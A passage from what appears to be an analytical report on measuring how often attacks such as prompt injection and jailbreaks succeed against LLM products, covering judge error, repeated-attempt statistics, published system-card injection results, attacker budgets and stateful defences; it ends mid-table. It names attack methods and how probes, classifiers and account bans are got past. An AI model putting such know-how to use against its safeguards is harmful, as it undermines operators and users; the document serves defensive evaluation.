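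A judge can have high overall accuracy and still report many false successes. One judge Mu tested agreed with the human labels on 85.5 percent of the replies in the smaller set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

Judges also make more mistakes on some subjects and models than on others. The evaluators used by Timm and colleagues wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of failed attempts about chemical weapons, but less than 3 percent in every other area. They missed a third of the successes in biology and 11 percent in cybersecurity. In the Best-of-N study, Hughes and colleagues found a false positive rate of 1 percent for GPT-4o but 43 percent for a model with a defence called circuit breaking, which can make a model produce incoherent text. (These figures appear to be shares of the flagged replies, not of all failed attempts.)

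This variation can make equally vulnerable products look different. If a is the true success rate, s is the share of successes the judge catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge scores 80 percent of replies correctly on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 percent.

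*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results, with four judges doing little better than chance on average. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the set left out most ordinary refusals. The result is a reason to doubt the replies a test reports as successes, but it doesn't measure the judges' accuracy across all attempts.

Judges can also miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for agents that handle transactions detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that, without human labels, a reported rate of zero from such a judge can't establish any upper limit on the true rate.

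### What it costs to reduce judge error

A program that checks what happened can replace the judge in some scenarios. For the support assistant, the team can put a unique fake password in a test database and search outgoing messages for it. This costs almost nothing per attempt and produces practically no false successes. But someone has to write a check for each scenario and give it access to the product's actions. A search for the exact password would also miss an encoded copy, and such checks can't determine whether a page of instructions is dangerous.

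A second judge roughly doubles the cost of scoring. If two judges each wrongly flag 2.3 percent of failed attempts and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a success cuts the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts from 90 percent to about 5 percent. In practice the gain is smaller because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some harmful requests, judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Requiring agreement also misses more real successes.

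People can review the flagged replies instead. If a team makes 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and the judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of failures, reviewers will have to reject at most about 50 false successes. To calculate ASR@100, they can stop reading a scenario's replies once they confirm one success. Some judges are usually right when they report a success. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the successes reported by a majority vote of three models.

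Reviewing only flagged replies doesn't reveal missed successes, so the team also needs to read a sample of the unflagged replies. This takes time and can expose reviewers to disturbing material, and reviewers can still disagree. Two people who independently labelled part of the sample for Timm and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

If the team knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in the notation above is:

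estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With the error rates from Timm and colleagues, a measured attempt-level ASR of 5 percent becomes (5 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or about 3.6 percent. A measured rate of 2 percent would give a negative result, because false successes alone should have produced a rate of 2.3 percent. In that case, the team has little evidence of any real successes, and the error rates may not apply to its test.

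The main drawback of this correction is that it needs human-labelled replies to estimate s and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that the formula becomes unstable with a weak judge. If a judge flags 60 percent of successes and 50 percent of failures, each percentage point of error in the measured rate becomes ten in the corrected one. Error rates for single replies can't directly correct ASR@k, because ASR@k counts scenarios rather than individual replies.

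### Success on every repeat

ASR@10 treats an attack that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works every time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm propose a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts an attack prompt as successful only if the result is judged harmful in all k evaluations. They tested four attacks, including Best-of-N, on five open models, with two versions of the Llama Guard judge.

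Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For PAIR, an attack in which an LLM revises the prompt, the rate fell from 96 to 80 percent. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The decline came from randomness in the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate was the same with ten evaluations as with one. For Crescendo, an attack that builds up over a conversation, 86 percent of prompts passed all ten evaluations at a temperature of 0, but only 32 percent did at a temperature of 1. These results are good evidence that a judge should run at temperature 0, but weaker evidence about how reliably the attacks work on the target models, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

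The team also used the stricter rule when creating attacks, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the share of prompts that later passed all ten evaluations by 12 to 30 percentage points compared with accepting a prompt after one harmful verdict. All the target models were open models with limited safety training. At least one part of the study used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict there could move the rate by ten percentage points.

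If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. An attack that works 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, though it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

An attacker trying to steal the password needs only one success, so the share of scenarios with any success is the right measure of risk, provided that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. The share in which every attempt succeeds would be a misleading measure of a product's safety, because it falls as testers make more attempts. It is better for checking a claim that a published attack is reliable, or for choosing attacks for later tests. When the attacker has only one chance, as with an email that an agent will read once, the right measure is p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

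Measuring a success rate for each attack, as Freenor and colleagues did by repeating their attacks word for word, is more informative than either extreme. The average of these rates is the success rate expected from trying each attack once, so a single-try test can estimate the average but not how much the rates vary between attacks.

Suppose one attack generator produces attacks that each work 10 percent of the time. With a second generator, one in ten attacks works every time and the rest never work. Both average a 10 percent success rate, but an attacker who finds a working attack from the second generator can reuse it indefinitely.

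Freenor and colleagues used the individual rates to improve their generator. They showed an LLM pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and asked it to revise the generator's instructions. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. However, the experiment took 19,200 attempts. GPT-4o also served as attacker, target and judge, all at temperature 1, so some of the measured variation may have come from the judge.

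### What a reported rate must state

Promptfoo, Nguyen and colleagues, and Monteuuis and colleagues all propose reporting lists. For a test of an LLM product, the essential items are:

- **Unit:** whether the rate counts attempts, scenarios or whole searches, and whether near-identical attacks count separately.
- **Success rule:** whether a scenario needs one success or success every time, and exactly what counts as harm.
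- **Budget:** the number of attempts per scenario, and whether testing stopped at the first success.
- **Attack:** the method and its settings, including whether it adapted to replies and whether the rate is for the best configuration or the average.
- **Scenarios:** how many there were, how the team chose them, and how many succeeded without an attack.
- **Product:** the date, model version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and sampling settings.
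- **Judge:** the model or program, its instructions and temperature, and its error rates on replies from this product.
- **Uncertainty:** the raw counts and a confidence interval.

For the support assistant, a usable result might read: "ASR@100 was 12 percent (12 of 100 scenarios; 95 percent confidence interval 7 to 20 percent). We made 100 attempts per scenario, each in a new conversation, using a fixed set of attacks and without stopping early. Without an attack, no scenario broke in 100 attempts. We tested the production configuration of 3 December, and a person confirmed at least one success in each broken scenario." The test record would hold the remaining details.

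## What developers report when they allow many attempts

AI companies test new models before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's cards are useful for studying repeated attempts because they give success rates for prompt injection both per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers four tests. One uses a stored collection of attacks, and in the other three the model is attacked while it writes code, operates a computer or browses the web.

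### Fifteen attacks from a stored collection

The first test is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public red-teaming contests, built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies. In its 28 scenarios, an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface, and the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data, deleted files or an unwanted payment. Contest participants supplied the attacks. After removing duplicates, the organizers kept 1,130 that worked well across several models, about 40 per scenario.

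The benchmark gives the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Each attempt uses a different stored attack. The test is static, meaning nobody revises the attacks while it runs. The last column of the table shows what the formula for independent attempts predicts, assuming every scenario is equally easy to break.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 attempts |
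|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

(The predictions are approximate. The published rates are rounded, and 15 different attacks from a list of 40 find a working one slightly more often than 15 independent draws would.)

All three models did better than predicted, which suggests that successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. This concentration seems to have been strongest for Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model, so the gap between the models depends on the number of attempts. The attack success rate against Sol was about 15 times that against Opus 5 with one attempt and ten times with 15, but a single attempt against Sol still succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5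 percent within 15 attempts.

Anthropic had its own models tested without additional safeguards, while competitors' models were tested through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That should have favoured the competitors, but the choice of attacks may have favoured Claude, because an attack written for one model often fails on another.

### Two hundred attempts at each coding task

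The coding test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Its developers trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. They then ran it on the same scenarios against Opus 5, which it had not trained against, with 200 attempts per scenario.

With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts, Anthropic reports an attempt-level ASR of 0.56 percent, or about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so ASR@200 was 32.5 percent. If every attempt in every scenario had had the same 0.56 percent chance, the expected rate would have been:

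1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 67%

If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have broken, twice as many as actually did. Instead, the 45 successes averaged 3.5 per broken scenario, and 27 scenarios never broke. Either some scenarios were much easier than others, or the attempts within a scenario were too similar to be independent. The published totals aren't enough to tell which, but a count of successes for each scenario would help.

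Any of the 27 scenarios that went unbroken for 200 attempts could still have an attack success rate of up to 1.5 percent per attempt, by the rule of three. The sample of 40 scenarios is also small. Even if it were typical of coding work, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of scenarios that break within 200 attempts would be 20 to 48 percent.

### Computer use and browsing

Anthropic also ran Shade on 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, again with 200 attempts at each. For the browser test, professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments not used in the models' training. The model faced ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, both with thinking on. Each cell gives the attack success rate per attempt, followed by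 the number of scenarios broken.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
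| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

For Opus 5 without safeguards, the attack success rates per attempt are almost identical in coding and computer use, at 0.56 and 0.54 percent. But at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios, compared with only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 7.5 percent of attempts on that one scenario worked, which accounts for all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes. An attacker would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed at that task, but might never succeed at any of the others. Because there were so few scenarios, the 95 percent interval for the share of computer-use scenarios that can be broken runs from 1 to 31 percent.

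The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented it as a sign that the biggest security flaw in AI agents may be solved. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is good evidence that the average success rate across these environments is below about 0.25 percent. It is much weaker evidence about any single environment, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

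### Why safeguards lower one rate more than the other

The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards. The probes inspect whatever a tool returns, such as a file or a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used a stronger safeguard called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

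In coding, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 by 70 percent but the number of broken scenarios by only 35 percent. The formula for repeated attempts explains the difference. Suppose the probes stop 70 percent of successful attacks in every scenario. In an easy scenario, the success rate per attempt might fall from 20 to 6 percent, and at least one of 200 attempts is still practically certain to succeed. In a hard scenario, the rate might fall from 0.5 to 0.15 percent, which lowers the chance of a break within 200 attempts from 63 to 26 percent. The probes therefore protect mainly the hard scenarios. On Opus 5, where most scenarios were already hard, the number broken fell by about as much as the share of successful attempts.

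The increase from seven to eight broken scenarios in computer use is presumably due to chance, since a filter that only blocks attacks should not help the attacker. Anthropic gives the same explanation for a smaller discrepancy in the Opus 5 results, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts.

For a safeguard to have a 95 percent chance of withstanding all 200 attempts at a scenario, no more than about one attempt in 3,900 can succeed. Probes that stop four attacks in five meet that limit only if nearly all the attacks would have failed without them.

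### A stronger attacker, two months later

In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card also includes new measurements of Opus 5. Gray Swan had made Shade stronger by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The tests used the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the results with thinking on.

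| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker broke every scenario on Opus 5, usually on the first attempt, so allowing more attempts hardly mattered. It had mattered a great deal with the earlier attacker, whose single attempts nearly always failed. The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by 80 percent, to 18 percent, but all 40 scenarios still broke. At that rate, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average instead of one.

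This attacker, like the earlier one, had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this setup far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions but plans to use it as its main coding benchmark. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't predict how often an unprepared attacker would succeed. Given that result, however, the July figure of 0.56 percent can't be treated as a property of Opus 5, because it depended on an attacker that had been prepared for older models and had less training. The coding tests also measured probes alone, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, now uses auto mode by default. Auto mode's second layer might have stopped many of these attacks.

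The earlier attacker's results on Opus 5 also changed, rising from 13 broken scenarios in July to 27 in September. The likely cause is another safeguard, which the September tests included for the first time. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's products pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the coding requests sent to Opus 5 and 95 percent of those sent to Fable 5.1. When it answered for Fable 5.1, 9.77 percent of attacks succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these looked least like hacking and may have contained weaker attacks.

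A defence against one kind of misuse thus made the product easier to hijack by bringing in a weaker model. The browser test shows the same effect. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 20 of those succeeded after Opus 4.8 had taken over, which happened in only 11 percent of attempts. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of the successful attacks.

Gray Swan also found an error in the earlier cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had allowed the models to think, because a default setting had changed. With the setting corrected, the attack success rate on Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 3.57 percent, not the 0.39 percent reported in the July card. With thinking on, it was 0.18 percent in the same round of tests. The July card had therefore made the two settings look equally safe, although the attack success rate was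 about 20 times as high without thinking.

### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2

System cards from successive models seem to offer a history of progress, but the tests changed along with the models.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attacks succeeded against the model, released in November 2025, on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART). The success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Rates for competing models were as high as 92 percent. If all scenarios had been equally easy to attack, the rates for Opus 4.5 would have been 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100. The actual rate was close to that prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so a tester who stopped at ten would have had little sign that some scenarios were harder.

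Claude Opus 4.6's results in February 2026 depended on where the agent worked. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with thinking on, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them, a difference of only three.

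Opus 4.8 followed in the first half of 2026, with the 7 percent attack success rates in coding and computer use shown above. Compared with Opus 4.6, it looks much more robust in graphical interfaces and less robust in coding, though changes to the attacker may explain some of the difference. But the blog cozypet notes that Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as less robust to injection than Opus 4.7, so newer models have not always been safer. Opus 5 then resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in every July test.

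Between these releases, Anthropic stopped reporting ART. Its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and Anthropic found that the benchmark no longer distinguished one model from the next. In June 2026, Anthropic replaced it with the IPI benchmark, which has more realistic scenarios, but IPI results can't be compared with ART results to measure progress. The 63 percent for Opus 4.5 is a rate for 100 attempts on one set of attacks, and the 2.0 percent for Opus 5 is a rate for 15 attempts on another.

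The IPI benchmark has also changed, and the September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On it, the attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8 percent, more than twice the July figure for the same model. Fable 5.1 had the best result so far, at 0.1 percent with one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15, based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Most successful attacks were in graphical interfaces, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in coding. The benchmark uses stored attacks. The same card reports that Shade, a stronger attacker trained for the scenarios, succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against the same model, with the fallback included.

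Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply says that the new model is more resistant. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts this with the improvement for web pages and tools. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the behaviours that may require changes to a product.

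This weakness could affect a product like the support assistant if an employee copies the stranger's ticket into a chat and asks for a summary, because the hidden line would then be part of the user's own message. A team that had tested only tickets the assistant fetched through a tool could upgrade to Opus 5.5, see attack success rates hold steady or fall, and miss the new exposure.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026 with a card that again covers prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Results for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 shouldn't be assumed to apply to these newer models, particularly since Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 gave very different results under the same attacks.

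### Figures for other companies' models

Gray Swan's benchmark also covers models from other developers. In the September version, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of these, at 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic decided which models to include and published the figures in its own card.

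One of those decisions is which models to compare. Anthropic now leaves out the models that contest participants attacked, because participants tailor their attacks to those models, which then tend to do worse on the stored attacks later. The remaining models face only attacks written for other targets, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes all of their rates look better.

Press comparisons of what companies disclose quickly become outdated. VentureBeat wrote that the Opus 4.8 system card, unlike others, gave separate results for coding, browsing and other settings. That comparison covered an earlier generation of models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released new ones since. It also compared system cards, but developers publish such results elsewhere too. For example, Google DeepMind published unfavourable results for Gemini 4 Argon in its study of attacks by teams of agents.

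Even when companies publish figures, they are hard to compare because they count different things. The Google study counted queries within one coordinated search, the IPI benchmark counts stored attacks, and Shade counts attempts by a trained attacker. A company choosing a model for its product would learn more by running the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on each candidate in its own configuration.

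### Developers testing their own models

Anthropic benefits from good results, and it chooses the tests, safeguards and settings in its system cards. It has also published results that count against it, such as the 40 broken scenarios and the misconfigured thinking setting. Both relied partly on an outside company, Gray Swan, which built the stronger attacker in the first case and found the error in the second.

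Earlier cards included an outside check from a live bug bounty, which paid people to report flaws they found by attacking Anthropic's newest model directly. The July card did not include this check, and Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card. The coding attacker had learned from older models, so the July coding results don't show how well someone could do by practising on Opus 5 itself. In other respects the test favoured the attacker, who knew the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, more than Anthropic expects most real attackers to get.

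## Whether attackers in production get many attempts

Anthropic describes its tests with Shade as a "deliberately permissive threat model". The company argues that real attackers usually don't get to practice on the scenarios or make 200 attempts at each, as Shade does, because they don't know how the target product is set up and every further attempt makes detection more likely. If that is right, a scenario in which Shade first succeeds on the 150th attempt may never be exploited in production. The strength of this argument depends on how the attacker reaches the product.

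### Why attempts can be cheap

An attempt through a chat window or an API (the interface that lets software query a model directly) is a message that a script can send. In the Best-of-N study, sending 100 variations of each request to GPT-4o cost $9. An email to an AI agent costs the sender almost nothing, and the agent's owner pays for the tokens needed to read it.

Attackers can also obtain many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic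 attributed a later campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, the average account had enough exchanges in a day for 200 attempts at each of four scenarios.

These campaigns were meant for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than for jailbreaking, and many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. The same number of jailbreak attempts would probably attract attention sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case closer to a jailbreak, in which someone sent over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal reasoning that Google normally only summarizes for users. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the attempts apparently achieved little.

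An attacker can also practice on another system, where the target's rate limits and logs don't apply. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on a stand-in system, and 33 percent of those attacks worked on a target they had never queried. Anthropic's argument still partly applies, because the attacker has to guess the real product's system prompt, tools and safeguards.

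Some criminals and spies already work by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent attackers "continuously test our safeguards". It also describes a group linked to Russian espionage whose AI agents checked whether security software detected the group's malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group had automated the same loop of testing and revising that an adaptive attack uses, though its targets were ordinary computers, not LLM products.

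### What stops an attacker from trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the company to ban the account with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has this chance of success:

P(success before a ban) = p / (p + d × (1 − p))

If p is 1 percent and d is 5 percent, an attacker with one account has about a 17 percent chance of success, and the average account lasts about 17 attempts. Without bans, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. With bans, an attacker with ten accounts that the company can't link still has an 84 percent chance. Bans therefore work well only if new accounts are hard to get or the company can link accounts held by the same person.

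Identity checks, such as requiring a payment card, make new accounts harder to get. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. Such checks don't stop someone who uses a real customer's account. In its September report, Anthropic described an attacker who had used a stolen API key for about three weeks.

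A rate limit slows an attacker down, which mainly gives the company more time to notice, but it doesn't cap the total number of attempts. A limit of 20 messages a day still allows 600 in 30 days, enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success if each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding.

A limit of 20 queries a day does rule out the most demanding attacks, at least from one account. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) needed about 660,000 queries to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, which would take 90 years at that rate. The attack also set off so many warnings that, according to the paper, many systems would probably ban the attacker under realistic conditions. No participant in the bug bounty for these filters had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works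 across many forbidden requests. The automated attack got further, but it still relied on a jailbreak found by a person to get past the model itself.

### Recognizing repeated queries

Most filters in use judge each message separately, so the 600th variation of a request gets the same scrutiny as the first. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that also looks for groups of similar messages. The filter converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds it to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Once a group has five messages, a second LLM reads a sample and decides whether together they look like an attack. If they do, the filter blocks every later message that falls into the group. Groups include messages from all users, so opening new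 accounts does not by itself help the attacker.

The team attacked the filter with 35 harmful requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, with up to 250,000 queries per request, succeeded on 77 percent of them when the filter judged each message separately and on none when it also judged groups. For the prompt-revising attack PAIR, the success rate fell from 80 to 9 percent with up to 9,600 queries per request. Against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the filter recognized the attack within a few queries every time. An attacker with a nominal budget of 250,000 attempts therefore had only a handful of useful ones. (The test counted a success when the filter let a harmful request through, whether or not a model would have answered it.)

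Such a filter is hard to run on a real product because ordinary users also repeat one another. After an outage, hundreds of customers may send the support assistant nearly the same question, and a filter that mistook the group for an attack would block them all. Sabolić and colleagues also show that attackers who know about the defence can adapt to it and reach success rates of up to 100 percent. Grouping therefore stops simple repetition and standard attack software much more reliably than it stops a skilled attacker who expects it.

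In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, which mostly used Gemini as a tool for their other work. One group based in China used Gemini several days a week. Its requests for help that broke the rules triggered safety systems, and Gemini refused them. Google later disabled the group's accounts. Google's report also describes Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers present it as an independent model. It actually runs on jailbroken commercial models, so somebody had evidently found jailbreaks that worked well enough to sell. Reports from AI companies can't show how common this is, because companies can only describe the attackers they detect.

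### From one bad output to actual harm

A real attacker may need several more things to happen after an attempt that a test would count as a success. For the support assistant, the reply containing the password has to reach the stranger, and the password has to work from outside the company.

Suppose the assistant leaks the password in 5 percent of its replies, but a filter on outgoing messages stops four leaks in five. Each attempt then has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and the stranger's chance of getting the password within fourteen attempts falls from 51 to 13 percent. More attempts can overcome a filter that works most of the time, but not a fixed barrier, such as a database that accepts connections only from inside the company's network.

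Other attacks cause harm without further steps, such as an injection that makes an agent delete a customer's files or send a payment. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general but can increasingly be blocked in specific cases. That is a good reason to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

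### One hidden instruction, many readers

An attacker who can't try the same victim repeatedly may still reach many victims once each. Anthropic points out that a single hidden instruction in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target.

Suppose the instruction has a 0.05 percent chance of working each time an agent reads the page, and 10,000 agents read it. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.0005, or five. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

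1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

A tester could easily miss this risk, because even if they had an agent read the page 1,000 times, there would be a 61 percent chance that the attack would never succeed.

In practice, the readings may not be independent, because many of the agents run the same model with the same system prompt and safeguards. Random sampling and the users' different tasks still cause some variation, but a text that exploits a shared weakness can work on many agents, while another text works on none. The table shows three ways a newly written text could average a 0.05 percent success rate per reading.

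| How often texts work | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Typical number if any succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text works in 0.05% of readings | 5 | 99.3% | About 5 |
| One text in 100 works in 5% of readings, the rest never | 5 | 1% | About 500 |
| One text in 2,000 works on every agent, the rest never | 5 | 0.05% | 10,000 |

Correlation leaves the expected number of victims unchanged but makes successful attacks rarer and much larger. It also changes what counts as an attempt. In the second row, more readings of the same text hardly help the attacker, but publishing 100 different texts raises the chance of at least one success to about 63 percent. Testing each text on a copy of the agent before publishing it would help even more. A text that works 5 percent of the time would probably succeed at least once within a few dozen tries.

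Identical agents also help the defender. Five hundred agents doing the same strange thing are easier to notice than five, and a single update can then protect all of them.

Differences between the agents, however, don't necessarily reduce the risk. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 agents are vulnerable, but the instruction works on each of those 0.5 percent of the time, the expected number of successes is still five. The chance of at least one success is still 99.3 percent if the readings are independent.

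### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes how he gave an agent an email address and invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to make it leak a file of secrets. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model and about 15 lines of security instructions. Within three days of the invitation in February 2026, 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails without getting the secrets.

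Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts by June, and none had succeeded. The attempts cost the organizer $500 in tokens, or about eight cents each. A limit outside the product also interrupted the attackers when Google suspended the agent's email account because so many messages were arriving. Irrarázaval needed three days to get the account back.

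By the rule of three, no successes in 6,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the average success rate. This is the rate in the web page example, where 10,000 readings produced five expected successes. An assistant that resisted all 6,000 attempts could therefore still pose a serious risk in a product with many users.

Even that bound is too optimistic, because the emails were not independent attempts. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent in an ordinary inbox would have no such warning before the first malicious email arrived.

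The number of attempts per person was also small, about three on average. The challenge is therefore better evidence about many people making a few tries each than about one determined attacker making thousands. Most participants sent one-off messages, and the agent did not answer every email, so they had little feedback. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Fake support tickets and messages from supposed authorities came closer to working than blunt commands to ignore the instructions. Irarrázaval also suspects that an attack would have succeeded against a weaker model.

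Willison takes the result as a sign that AI companies' training against injections is working. He still advises against deploying a product in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Another test supports his caution. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that an OpenClaw agent leaked fake access keys and customer records when the security company Varonis tried phishing techniques on it. The results may differ because OpenClaw can run with different models and instructions, but the challenge didn't establish that OpenClaw agents are safe from email attacks.

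### Choosing a realistic number of attempts

No public survey measures how many attempts real attackers make. The last column of the table gives rough estimates for a product with ordinary monitoring, based on the costs and controls above.

| How the attacker gets in | Cost of one attempt | Who can see it | Realistic k |
|---|---|---|---|
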